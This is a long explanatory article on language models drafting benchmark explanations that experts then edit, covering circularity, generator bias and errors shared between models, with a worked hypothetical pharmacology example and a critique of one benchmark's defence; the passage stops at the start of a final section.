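# Benchmark explanations drafted by language models and edited by experts: circularity, bias and shared errors

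## What benchmark explanations are for and how models come to draft them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to test and compare models. Many benchmarks also include a written explanation, often called a rationale, of why each answer is correct. In a growing number of benchmarks, a language model (the drafting model) writes the first version of the explanation, and a human expert (the editor) then checks and changes it.

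Models are used to draft benchmark explanations mostly because having people write them is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of methods for grading model answers, gives the example of the medical benchmark HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. The survey calls the cost of this approach prohibitive and gives it as the motive for automated drafting. A draft gives the expert something to correct instead of a blank page, however much time that saves. But it also puts a model's text into the benchmark used to measure models. Some of the drafting model's mistakes and habits of style and selection can survive the editing and benefit other models that share them.

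### The parts of a question

A hypothetical benchmark has 500 pharmacology questions. Pharmacists wrote the questions and settled the answers, a language model drafted the explanations, and pharmacists edited the drafts. One question concerns phenytoin, an epilepsy drug.

| Part | Content for the phenytoin question |
|---|---|
| Question | A patient takes 300 mg of phenytoin a day. The doctor raises the dose by a third, to 400 mg. What happens to the steady level of the drug in the blood? (A) It stays the same. (B) It rises by less than a third. (C) It rises by a third. (D) It rises by more than a third. |
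| Answer key | D |
| Explanation | Enzymes in the liver break phenytoin down. At ordinary doses they already work close to their limit, so removal cannot keep pace with the larger dose, and the level rises by more than the dose did. |
| Key steps | 1. The liver breaks phenytoin down. 2. Its enzymes are close to their limit at ordinary doses. 3. Removal cannot keep pace with the larger dose. 4. The level rises by more than a third. |
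| Rubric | 1 point for naming the liver; 2 points for the enzymes' limit; 1 point for the correct conclusion; 1 point for advising a new blood test after the change. |

The answer key is only the recorded correct answer. Key steps are the explanation divided into separate statements that a sound answer should reach. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, and it can include criteria that are not in the explanation, like the blood test here. The reference is whichever of these a grader compares an answer with.

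A benchmark item's problem, answer and explanation can each be wrong separately. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark across many subjects, and judged each of the three parts separately. Only 668 items passed the first check unchanged. Among the mathematics items that did not, the auditors judged 36.8% of the answers and 65.9% of the explanations invalid; in biology and medicine, the figures were 38.2% and 66.4%. These percentages cover only items that had already failed the first check, so they overstate the error rate of the whole benchmark. Still, a correct answer is weak evidence that its explanation is correct.

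### How a bad explanation reaches a score

Some explanations are only documentation, included in the data file so that a user who doubts an answer can look up the reasoning. A mistake in one misleads that user without changing any model's score. In Humanity's Last Exam, for example, standard scoring uses only the problem and the answer, so Zhai and colleagues left items with faulty explanations but sound answers out of their comparison of scores before and after revision.

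Reviewers can also treat the explanation as evidence that the key is right, so it can affect scores indirectly. One item in the audit concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The recorded answer was "less than 1", which the explanation attributed to small numerical differences between computations on the graphics chip. From this, a reviewer could see that the item's author had confused a quirk of hardware with a property of the algorithm, whose acceptance rate is exactly 1. A bad explanation can also lead a reviewer to replace a correct key. If a fluent draft wrongly argued that phenytoin levels rise in proportion to the dose, an auditor in a hurry might change the key from D to C, and every model that answered correctly would lose the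 point. The explanation cannot affect scores in this way if the key comes from an independent source and nobody revises it in light of the explanation.

When a benchmark scores reasoning, errors in an explanation can directly affect the scores, because a grader, usually a second language model called a judge model, compares each answer with the explanation or with something made from it. Suppose the draft for the phenytoin question named the kidneys instead of the liver, and the editor missed it. Key steps 1 and 2 would be wrong, while 3 and 4 would still be right. A model that reasoned correctly about the liver would then match only two of the four steps, while one that made the same mistake about the kidneys would match all four, even though both chose D and would tie on the answer key alone.

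*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning against published case reports, in which doctors describe how they reached a diagnosis. A language model extracted the doctors' reasons from each report as a numbered list. If R is the set of reasons in the report and T the set in the tested model's reasoning, the score for each case is |R ∩ T| / |R|, the share of the doctors' reasons that the model also gave. The benchmark averages this over all cases. In one case, doctors ruled out three other causes of a liver-transplant patient's psychosis before diagnosing schizophrenia. A small Llama model gave one of the three reasons and the wrong diagnosis. Extra reasons, right or wrong, don't lower the score, because a case report may not list every good one. The score does fall for every reason in R that the model leaves out, including any that don't belong in R.

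Rubrics extend the same dependence to scoring. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts wrote the reference answers and a language model (Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) drafted a rubric from each. Experts then rewrote the criteria and set their weights, at least one other expert reviewed them, and senior specialists spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Because the model worked from expert answers, it had less room to make errors about the subject, but it could still influence which parts of a good answer earn points.

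Finally, developers use explanations as training material. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on reasoning from their training cases and report average relative gains of 29% in diagnostic accuracy and 41% in recall of the doctors' reasons. Performance also improved on a separate set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so the models had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. The team needed a language model to turn the numbered reasons into continuous prose. To avoid introducing a stronger model's assumptions, they had each model write the prose for its own training examples. If the same pipeline produces both the training and the test explanations, a model can learn the pipeline's regular mistakes and then receive credit for repeating them in the test.

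### MME-CoT: from a model's explanation to key steps

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores how models reason about images. Of its 1,130 questions, 837 call for several steps of reasoning. For each of those, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question and the correct answer and had it write an explanation. The team reports that the explanations were more accurate this way than when the model received the question alone.

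Annotators then wrote the key steps with GPT-4o's text in front of them. They reduced each step to its simplest form and had to supply every solution when a problem had several. If GPT-4o had failed to produce a reasonable explanation, they worked out the solution themselves. They produced 3,865 key steps, some of them conclusions and some descriptions of the image.

GPT-4o was also the judge model, checking whether each key step occurred in a tested model's response. The recall score is the share of key steps it found. One geometry item shows two similar triangles and asks for the length of a side. Its five key steps are a description of the figure, the similarity of the triangles, the proportion between their sides, the length 9, and the choice of option D. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model, scored five out of five with a short textbook solution. The much larger QVQ-72B also arrived at 9, after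 a long passage in which it repeatedly mislabelled one of the triangles, and scored four.

GPT-4o was also among the models ranked. It had the highest recall, 51.2%, compared with 50.5% for QVQ-72B and 49.2% for Virgo-72B. But both of those models gave slightly more correct final answers on the reasoning questions (41.0% and 41.8%, against 40.6% for GPT-4o). Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models with long reasoning sometimes skip intermediate steps. Alternatively, the key steps may follow the path GPT-4o tends to take. The gaps are small, and the published results cannot separate the two explanations because there are no key steps that annotators wrote without GPT-4o's text.

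### AgroCoT: the model's reasoning as a draft

The 4,759 questions in AgroCoT are about farming, including pests, crop diseases and counts of plants in aerial photographs. *AgroCoT* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with more human work both before and after the model writes its draft. Agricultural experts first designed templates that specified what a good chain of reasoning should contain for each type of task. GPT-4o then received the image, the question, the answer options and the template, and wrote a draft. The listed inputs did not include the correct answer, so the team had to screen out drafts that ended in a wrong one. The team also flagged drafts that reached the right answer with thin or illogical reasoning.

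Twenty trained annotators, five undergraduates and fifteen graduate students, revised the drafts. They had backgrounds in agricultural science, computer science or related fields. They were instructed to check each draft against the image, the question and the answer, and not to simply preserve the original's language or reasoning pattern. Wen and colleagues report that the annotators edited, expanded or restructured more than 70% of the drafts. They argue that this reduces "teacher-style bias", an advantage for models that reason like GPT-4o, but the percentage of drafts edited doesn't measure how much of GPT-4o's style remained.

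The benchmark's own results are relevant to that argument but don't settle it. GPT-5 gave the most correct final answers, 63.5%, against 59.0% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 scored highest of all models on how well its reasoning steps matched the reference's, with 49.8 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 29.8. Human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.70 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. So the match score reflected something that mattered little to the raters. It may have been GPT-4o's style, which the closely related GPT-4.1 could well share. But GPT-5 comes from the same developer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different developer, scored 46.4. Length or layout would explain the pattern about as well as how closely the models are related.

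### Circularity, generator bias and shared error

The two pipelines run into three separate problems, and it helps to keep the names apart.

Circularity means scoring a model against material that it or a related model helped to write. Anyone can check for it by comparing the list of drafting models with the list of tested ones. It depends on how a benchmark was made, so MME-CoT is circular for GPT-4o even if every key step in it is perfect. In *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark on causal analysis, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models produced the 23 reference records for the part on study design. Because two Claude models were among those tested, *CausalVerify* gives no ranking for that part.

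Generator bias is a scoring advantage for answers that resemble the drafting model's style or choice of content, whether or not they are better. It can occur even when everything in the reference is correct. Suppose the drafting model tends to begin by calculating that 400 mg is 33% more than 300 mg. The statement is true, the pharmacist leaves it in, and it becomes a fifth key step. A model with the same tendency then scores five out of five, while an equally good answer that starts with the liver scores four.

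Circularity does not guarantee such an advantage. In another part of *CausalVerify*, GPT-4o worded the task descriptions for 70 scenarios. It was correct on 62.9% of those and 60.0% of the rest. The other six models showed a wider gap, with 51.2% correct on the scenarios GPT-4o had worded and 46.1% on the rest, so GPT-4o gained no visible advantage from its own wording. This result concerns only the wording of tasks, though, and style could affect scores more when reasoning is graded against a reference.

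A shared error is the same mistake made by the drafting model and by a model under test. The mistake about the kidneys in the phenytoin explanation is an example. It raises the score of a model that repeats it and lowers the score of a model that is correct, regardless of prose style. Even unrelated models can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

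A newer study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), has similar results. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs whose writing had the most similar structure averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086, so the least similar pairs agreed less often but still more than chance would predict. Both studies count wrong final answers, so they don't measure how often models share a wrong step on the way to a right answer, which matters most for explanations.

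### Three kinds of related model

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which two models can be related, which also apply to a drafting model and a model under test. They can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or they can belong to one family, with a common architecture and largely overlapping training data. If GPT-4o drafted a benchmark, the related models would be GPT-4o itself, any model trained on text it wrote, and others in its family, such as GPT-4.1.

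In an experiment by Li and colleagues, how strongly a judge model favored a related model depended on how the two were related. They trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had judge models choose between the two copies' responses. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its related copy exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that copy. The score was 23.6% when the judge was the model that generated the training answers, and 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, when the model that generated them descended from the judge. It was 8.9% when the judge and that model came from the same series of a model family, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series.

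These figures are more useful for ranking the relations than for predicting results on any benchmark. They all come from one pairing of models, and when the team paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the score for the same small model was −0.1%. The experiment also did not involve explanations or editors.

Outsiders also have difficulty establishing a model's descent, because most developers do not disclose their training data. In the leaderboard answers that Kim and colleagues studied, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

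## How errors in the draft change scores

A mistake in a draft affects scores only if the editor misses it. When that happens, the effect depends on which tested models make the same mistake.

### The measured score

Suppose a judge model compares the reasoning in each answer with the benchmark's explanation and either accepts or rejects it. Let r be the residual error rate, the share of references still wrong after editing. Let a be a model's accuracy on the items with sound references, and s the chance that its answer matches a reference that is wrong. Sound references make up 1 − r of the benchmark, so:

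measured score = (1 − r)a + rs

The true score differs only in the last term. If t is the chance that the model is right on an item whose reference is wrong, then:

true score = (1 − r)a + rt

The measured score therefore equals the true score plus r(s − t). It is too high if the model repeats the draft's mistakes more often than it gets those items right, and too low if the opposite is true. Two models with the same a differ in measured score by r(s1 − s2), even if their true scores are identical.

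To match a wrong reference, a model has to be wrong itself, which has probability 1 − t, and make the same mistake as the drafting model. If m is the probability of making that mistake, given that the model is wrong, then s = (1 − t)m. More capable models tend to have a higher t, and models more closely related to the drafting model tend to have a higher m. Most research on shared errors measures something close to m.

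### Three models on the pharmacology benchmark

In the hypothetical pharmacology benchmark, 75 of the 500 drafts contain an error. The pharmacists correct 45 of these, a catch rate of 60%. The other 30 explanations stay wrong, so r is 6%. Three models then take the test. One is related to the drafting model, one is unrelated but equally good, and one is unrelated and stronger.

| | Related model | Unrelated model | Stronger model |
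|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 470 sound items (a) | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Truly right on the other 30 (t) | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Matches the wrong reference on those 30 (s) | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| True score | 76.4% | 76.4% | 81.9% |
| Measured score | 79.4% | 77.0% | 77.7% |

The first two models each earn 376 points on the sound items. The related model gains another 21 by matching wrong references, for a total of 397 out of 500, and the unrelated model gains 9, for a total of 385. Each model is actually right on 382 items. The gap between their scores is 2.4 percentage points, which equals r(s1 − s2), or 0.06 × 0.40.

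The stronger model fares worst because it is right on 24 of the 30 items with wrong references but gets credit for only 3. Its true score is 5.5 points above the related model's, but its measured score is 1.7 points lower. Wrong references can lower newer models' scores in this way, as they did in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations.

To put the stronger model first, the pharmacists would have to correct at least 59 of the 75 errors instead of 45, a catch rate of 79%. If r is the share of items with uncorrected errors, the stronger model gains 0.02(1 − r) over the weaker one on the sound items and loses 0.60r on the others. The gain and loss are equal when r is about 3.2%, or 16 items.

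Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the bias unless the new questions have better references. For a score near 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so chance alone can produce a gap of 2.4 points. On 5,000 questions with the same r, the standard error would be smaller but the bias would be unchanged, so the 2.4-point gap would look like a solid result.

The example has no partial credit. If it did, a correct answer would still earn half the credit despite the kidney mistake in the phenytoin explanation. The formula still works if a and s stand for the average share of points earned, but errors confined to a few steps change scores less than errors that make a whole reference wrong. The formula also does not account for style, which can change a grade even when the reference is correct.

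Second, the example assumes that the judge follows a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones in four sets of factual questions and having thirteen judge models grade answers against the reference they were given. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by between 8 and 22 points with plausible wrong references, and by up to 49 with random ones. GPT-5's never fell by more than 3. Most often, the judges went wrong by rejecting an answer that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference agreed with the answer the judge would have given. So a judge that knows the right answer can lower s by failing to follow the reference, but one that shares the drafting model's mistake will grade answers according to it.

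### How often models make the same mistake

The table in the example implies that m, the share of a model's wrong answers that repeat the drafting model's mistake, is 87.5% for the related model and 37.5% for the unrelated one. Published figures suggest that 87.5% is possible for very closely related models and that 37.5% is somewhat low for unrelated ones.

Kim and colleagues found the 60% agreement between models that were both wrong on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, where each question had only three wrong options. They also studied 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Most of its 12,032 questions had ten options, so two wrong models choosing at random would have agreed 12.7% of the time, but they agreed 42.3% of the time. Near-copies agreed far more often. On Helm, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong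 answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

Sharing a developer or base architecture mattered much less. On the Hugging Face data, models from the same developer agreed 6.6 points more often, and sharing a base architecture was associated with another 7.6 points. On Helm, the same developer added only 2.2 points. In the pharmacology benchmark, a 14-point rise in m would give a related model an advantage of about 0.7 points (0.06 × 0.80 × 0.142). A near-copy with m at 97% would gain about 1.8 points over an ordinary model at 60%. The 2.4 points in the example are therefore worse than typical. Such a case could still happen, because the errors that editors miss are probably the plausible ones, and other models may be especially likely to make those too. None of these studies measured agreement on errors that an expert had checked and missed.

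Accuracy mattered more than family on Helm. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were common to other accurate models. Two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. The team's regression gives about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement that two models of given accuracy would reach by chance.

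Bradley reported the same finding in 2024 in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, which compared the wrong answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, Bradley calculated how many standard deviations their agreement was above what random choice would produce. The median across pairs was 13.15 and the lowest was 2.97. These numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure the size of the effect, because a small excess over thousands of questions also produces a large number of standard deviations.

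Averages also hide large differences between pairs. Tieman and Markou included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, among their ten benchmarks. They asked each model every question five times and compared all the answers of one model with all those of another. Of the comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong, they counted the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. Four pairs chosen from across the range had shares from 2.1% to 46.5%, and none of these pairs were sibling models. If one model in the top pair had written the references and nobody had edited them, the other model's s would have been at least 46.5%. (It would probably be higher, since the comparisons also include those in which only the second model was wrong.)

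Ding (2026) also used GPQA Diamond in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In a small exploratory check, GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected from their separate answering habits. In the main experiment, Ding sampled each model's answer 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Running a drafting model repeatedly and keeping its most frequent answer would not have removed errors like these.

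Different models' errors also coincide when there are no answer options, although multiple-choice tests might exaggerate the problem because a tempting wrong option can attract every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, the errors of different models had correlations between 0.37 and 0.60. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than between them. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answer keys changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause. However, these were small models, and an estimate is a single number, whereas an explanation has several steps that could be wrong.

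### A defence of benchmarks written by models

Developers who use a model's text as a reference have a defence against the charge of circularity, which *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) sets out in unusual detail. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote the benchmark's 57,750 pairs of questions and reference answers, which cover nine fields of engineering. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated a random tenth of the pairs for quality. No experts edited the references, so r is the drafting model's error rate, which nobody has measured. The defence is still worth testing here, because developers could equally offer it for an edited benchmark.

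Seven models each answered more than 5,000 of the questions. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, compared every answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30.

The defence rests on three premises. The first is that errors in the references affect all models equally, so they do not change the ranking. The second is that the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline, so the process is not circular. The third is that if a reference were wrong, at least one of the strongest models would contradict it and lose points, which would expose the error.

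### Whether errors affect all models equally

In terms of the formula, the first premise is that s is the same for every model. If it were, the scores would put the models in the correct order for the sound items but understate how far apart they are. Suppose all three models in the pharmacology example matched 30% of the wrong references. They would score 77.0%, 77.0% and 78.9%, which is the correct order. But the stronger model's lead would shrink from 5.5 points to 1.9, because it would get no credit for being right where the reference is wrong.

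The evidence on shared errors suggests that s varies between models, depending on how often a model is wrong and how closely its mistakes match the drafting model's. Even errors that no language model wrote can change a ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an experiment in which correctly labelled images were gradually removed from image-recognition tests, raising the share of mislabelled ones. At certain points two models swapped ranks, and the top scorer was less likely to be the best model on tests with many wrong labels.

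Kim and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a model supplies the key, by treating one model's answers as correct and scoring all the others against them. Whichever model supplied the key, this method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This is the formula with r equal to the whole error rate of the model that supplied the key. A stronger model gets no credit for answering a question correctly if the key is wrong.

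Goel and colleagues found a case in which a judge model reversed the ranking of two other models. They had Qwen2.5-72B judge written answers without a reference answer, so its own judgment took the place of an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against the actual answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge still tended to get higher scores after the team controlled for accuracy.

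For ERI, this suggests that GPT-5 Mini's errors should lower the scores of the top three models, which are larger, and make their lead over weaker models look smaller than it is. That leaves the order largely intact. But GPT-5, which ranked first, is closely related to GPT-5 Mini and may lose less than the other two, which could give it an advantage.

### Whether unrelated developers break the circle

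The second premise is wrong for ERI. OpenAI made the drafting model (GPT-5 Mini), the top-ranked model (GPT-5) and one of the three judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). Naser and colleagues report that the ranking was the same whichever judge they used, so GPT-4.1 Mini's grading alone can't explain GPT-5's first place. But all three judges compared the answers with the same references, which GPT-5 Mini drafted. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of each judge's quirks but doesn't correct a mistake in those references.

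A stricter version of the premise would keep the drafting model's developer out of the test and the jury altogether. That would remove near-copies from the same company, such as the two Llama models. It would miss a pair like the Google and Writer models on Helm, whose joint errors were almost identical, and it would not make the remaining errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The team converts such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

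effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4, so the models from three companies supplied less independent evidence than two judges with uncorrelated errors would have.

In the same study, strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between strong models and small open ones, it was 0.07. Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among the strong models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) had a similar result on a smaller scale. A Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, and adding a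 checker from another family did not reduce shared errors.

Neither study involved references drafted by a model, and the correlations would not carry over exactly. But they give reason to doubt that models are independent just because different companies developed them. Using a model from an unrelated developer is a sensible way to avoid the most obvious cases of dependence, but it doesn't replace measuring how often the models in question make the same mistakes.

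### Whether a strong model would expose a wrong reference

Naser and colleagues support the third premise with their own results. The three strongest models all scored 4.0 or higher on 68.8% of the items, which the team takes as a sign that those references are sound. These models scored 3.0 or lower on 1.7% of the items, which the team treats as an upper limit on the share of invented or false references. Smaller models outscored the strong ones on fewer than 0.1% of the items. The team considers that pattern the clearest sign of a false reference, because it would suggest that the small models repeated the falsehood and the strong ones corrected it.

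Some evidence supports the premise. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that Bradley studied, 160 were marked wrong for all 37 models. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, either the recorded answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The recorded answer is therefore worth rechecking when nearly every model chooses the same alternative.

In some subjects, models also tend to give different wrong answers, which makes agreement more informative. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same questions to four models from different families and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. They never did on two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If one of these models had written the reference answers for those problems, each wrong reference answer would have differed from at least one other model's answer.

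Comparing the models' answers would have worked less well on other tests. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of the GPQA questions, 4.0% of a set of olympiad problems and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions. If any one of the four had written the references, the other three would have agreed with its mistake on each of these questions, so the comparison would have missed it. Some of these cases may be errors in the official key, as Bradley's were. The models' consensus answer on GPQA was right only 37% of the time in this experiment, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

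A further difficulty is deciding how much disagreement should count as a warning. The pharmacology benchmark shows the trade-off, if for simplicity the three models' answers are independent of one another:

| Rule for flagging an item | Wrong references flagged (of 30) | Sound references flagged (of 470) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model disagrees with the reference | 29 | 223 |
| All three models disagree with it | 6 | 3 |

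The first rule finds nearly every wrong reference, but it flags half the benchmark, because the models are often wrong themselves. The second flags only 9 items, or 1.8% of the benchmark, although the residual error rate is 6%. Six of the 9 are errors, and the rule misses the other 24. Shared errors would make both rules miss more.

The 1.7% figure for ERI has the same weakness if an item counted only when all three strong models scored low. It would then include references that the strong models contradict but miss those whose errors they share, so it couldn't be an upper limit. The 68.8% figure uses the looser rule, but agreement among models is weak evidence where they make the same errors. No expert has examined why at least one strong model scored below 4.0 on the other 31.2% of items.

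Scores may also be high because the judge disregarded the reference. Lee and colleagues found that judges often rely on their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference. A judge that did this could give a correct answer 4 or 5 points even though the reference was wrong, and the item would then look sound.

Low scores can mislead too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks test items by a statistical sign that the answer key may be wrong. A few of the flagged items came from GPQA Diamond, and two experts had independently confirmed their keys. On these items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible but wrong option. Weaker models can therefore beat stronger ones on an item even when its key is correct.

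In many cases at least one model disagrees with the others, but it is hard to know which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the Colombian legal system. At least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Experts can use such disagreement to decide which references to check, but it can't replace them or reveal the items on which all the models agree and are wrong.

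### How much of the ERI ranking is secure

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong references it would take to overturn a result. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5, where two models can differ by at most 4 points on an item. If the two models scored equally on the items with correct references, at least 4.3% of the references would have to be wrong to produce the whole lead, assuming the maximum difference on every item with a wrong reference. With a more realistic difference of 1.5 points, about 11% would have to be wrong.

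If the true error rate were 1.7%, wrong references could account for at most 0.07 points, and GPT-5 would keep its first place. Its lead is therefore secure only if the third premise is correct, which cannot be confirmed from ERI's published results. DeepSeek V3.1's lead over the next model, Mistral 7B, is safer because it is larger, at 0.49 points. Even in the most extreme case, more than 12% of the references would have to be wrong to explain that gap, and at a difference of 1.5 points, about a third would. So the division between the three strongest models and the rest probably stands, whatever the order within the top group. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the references, which would estimate r directly.

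## Choosing the drafting model and what it is shown

Before editing begins, a benchmark's developers choose which model will write the drafts and what it will see besides the question. They can show or withhold the answer key, supply source texts, and use one model or several. They also decide whether to rank the drafting models on the finished benchmark. These choices affect how many errors reach the editors, which other models share those errors, and whether anyone notices a wrong answer in the key.

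### Showing the model the answer

The case for showing the model the answer is that its drafts are more accurate, as MME-CoT reported. Every draft also ends at the recorded answer, so nobody has to discard any for reaching a different one.

The drawback is that a model will also readily write a fluent justification of a wrong answer key. In *EVADE* (2025), models explained labels that state how one sentence in a pair bears on the other. They explained every possible label, or almost every one for the small Qwen-7B, which is more than a realistic range of human opinion would support.

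When a model has to justify a wrong answer, the break in its reasoning is sometimes easy to see. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models received a problem along with a student's wrong answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. A recurring failure was to solve the problem correctly and then add an unjustified step. In one case the model reached the right answer, 18, and then arbitrarily revised the calculation to get 36. If the key to the phenytoin question were wrongly recorded as C, a draft might describe the enzymes' limit correctly and then conclude, for no reason, that the level rises by exactly a third. An editor who finds a break like this should suspect an error in the key as well as in the draft.

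*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied models that labelled transcripts of classroom talk and found that their explanations of wrong labels were often fluent and syntactically complex, so polish does not help in spotting these errors. Showing a model the label can also change its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five small models make judgments with the labels reversed and then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the explanation differed substantially from the one the model had written without seeing a label.

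People find one-sided explanations persuasive, but there is weaker evidence that such explanations make them accept more wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and, based on the study's accuracy figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation justifying the answer accepted 75% and about 58%. Each group had only 25 people, so the five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance. A third group saw arguments for and against each answer, and accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. The participants could not solve the problems themselves, so these results may not apply to pharmacists,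 who should be able to answer the questions they review. Still, asking the drafting model for the strongest argument against the keyed answer takes little effort and gives the editor something to check.

### Withholding the answer

If the model doesn't see the key, its answer is a rough check on the key. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 500 keys in the pharmacology benchmark were wrong and that the drafting model picked the right option 90% of the time. It would disagree with 49 of the 490 correct keys and at least 9 of the 10 wrong ones. The pharmacists could then find nearly all the wrong keys by rechecking about 58 questions instead of 500.

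This works less well on a hard benchmark. A model that was right only half the time would disagree with 245 correct keys, and the pharmacists would have to recheck half the test. It also fails when the model and the author of the key choose the same plausible wrong answer. Polling more models doesn't reliably help, because they often make the same mistake, as they did on the Colombian law questions.

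Withholding the answer also leaves some drafts that argue for the wrong option. AgroCoT had to screen these out. Discarding them automatically is risky, because if the answer key is wrong, the filter removes the correct drafts and keeps the ones that share the key's mistake. It's safer to count the drafts that disagree with the key before deleting any.

The two approaches combine easily. The model first answers without the key. If its answer matches the key, its draft goes to the editor. If not, an expert settles the answer before anyone shows the model the key and requests a new draft. This takes some expert time and a second request for some questions, but I expect the benefit to outweigh the extra work for most benchmarks with human-written keys. It doesn't help with drafts that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like the one that named the kidneys.

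### Tying the draft to a source

Developers can also give the drafting model a textbook chapter, guideline or case report and require it to cite a passage for each step. The pharmacist can then check the claim about the liver against the cited passage instead of against memory. MedCaseReasoning uses a strict form of this, in which the model only has to find the doctors' reasons in a case report. The classroom study gives some indirect support for this approach, because explanations of correct labels were more often grounded in observable evidence from the transcript, while explanations of wrong labels relied more on speculation.

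A genuine citation can fail to support the step, so somebody has to read the passage. Sources can also be outdated, and for some questions no source states the key inference. Because the drafting model still chooses which passages to use, a draft with a sound citation for every line can favour models that select the same facts, even though it contains fewer errors.

### How much a generated test favours its author

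The choice of drafting model matters most if models do better on material they wrote themselves. The best measurements of this come from tests written entirely by models, with no expert editing.

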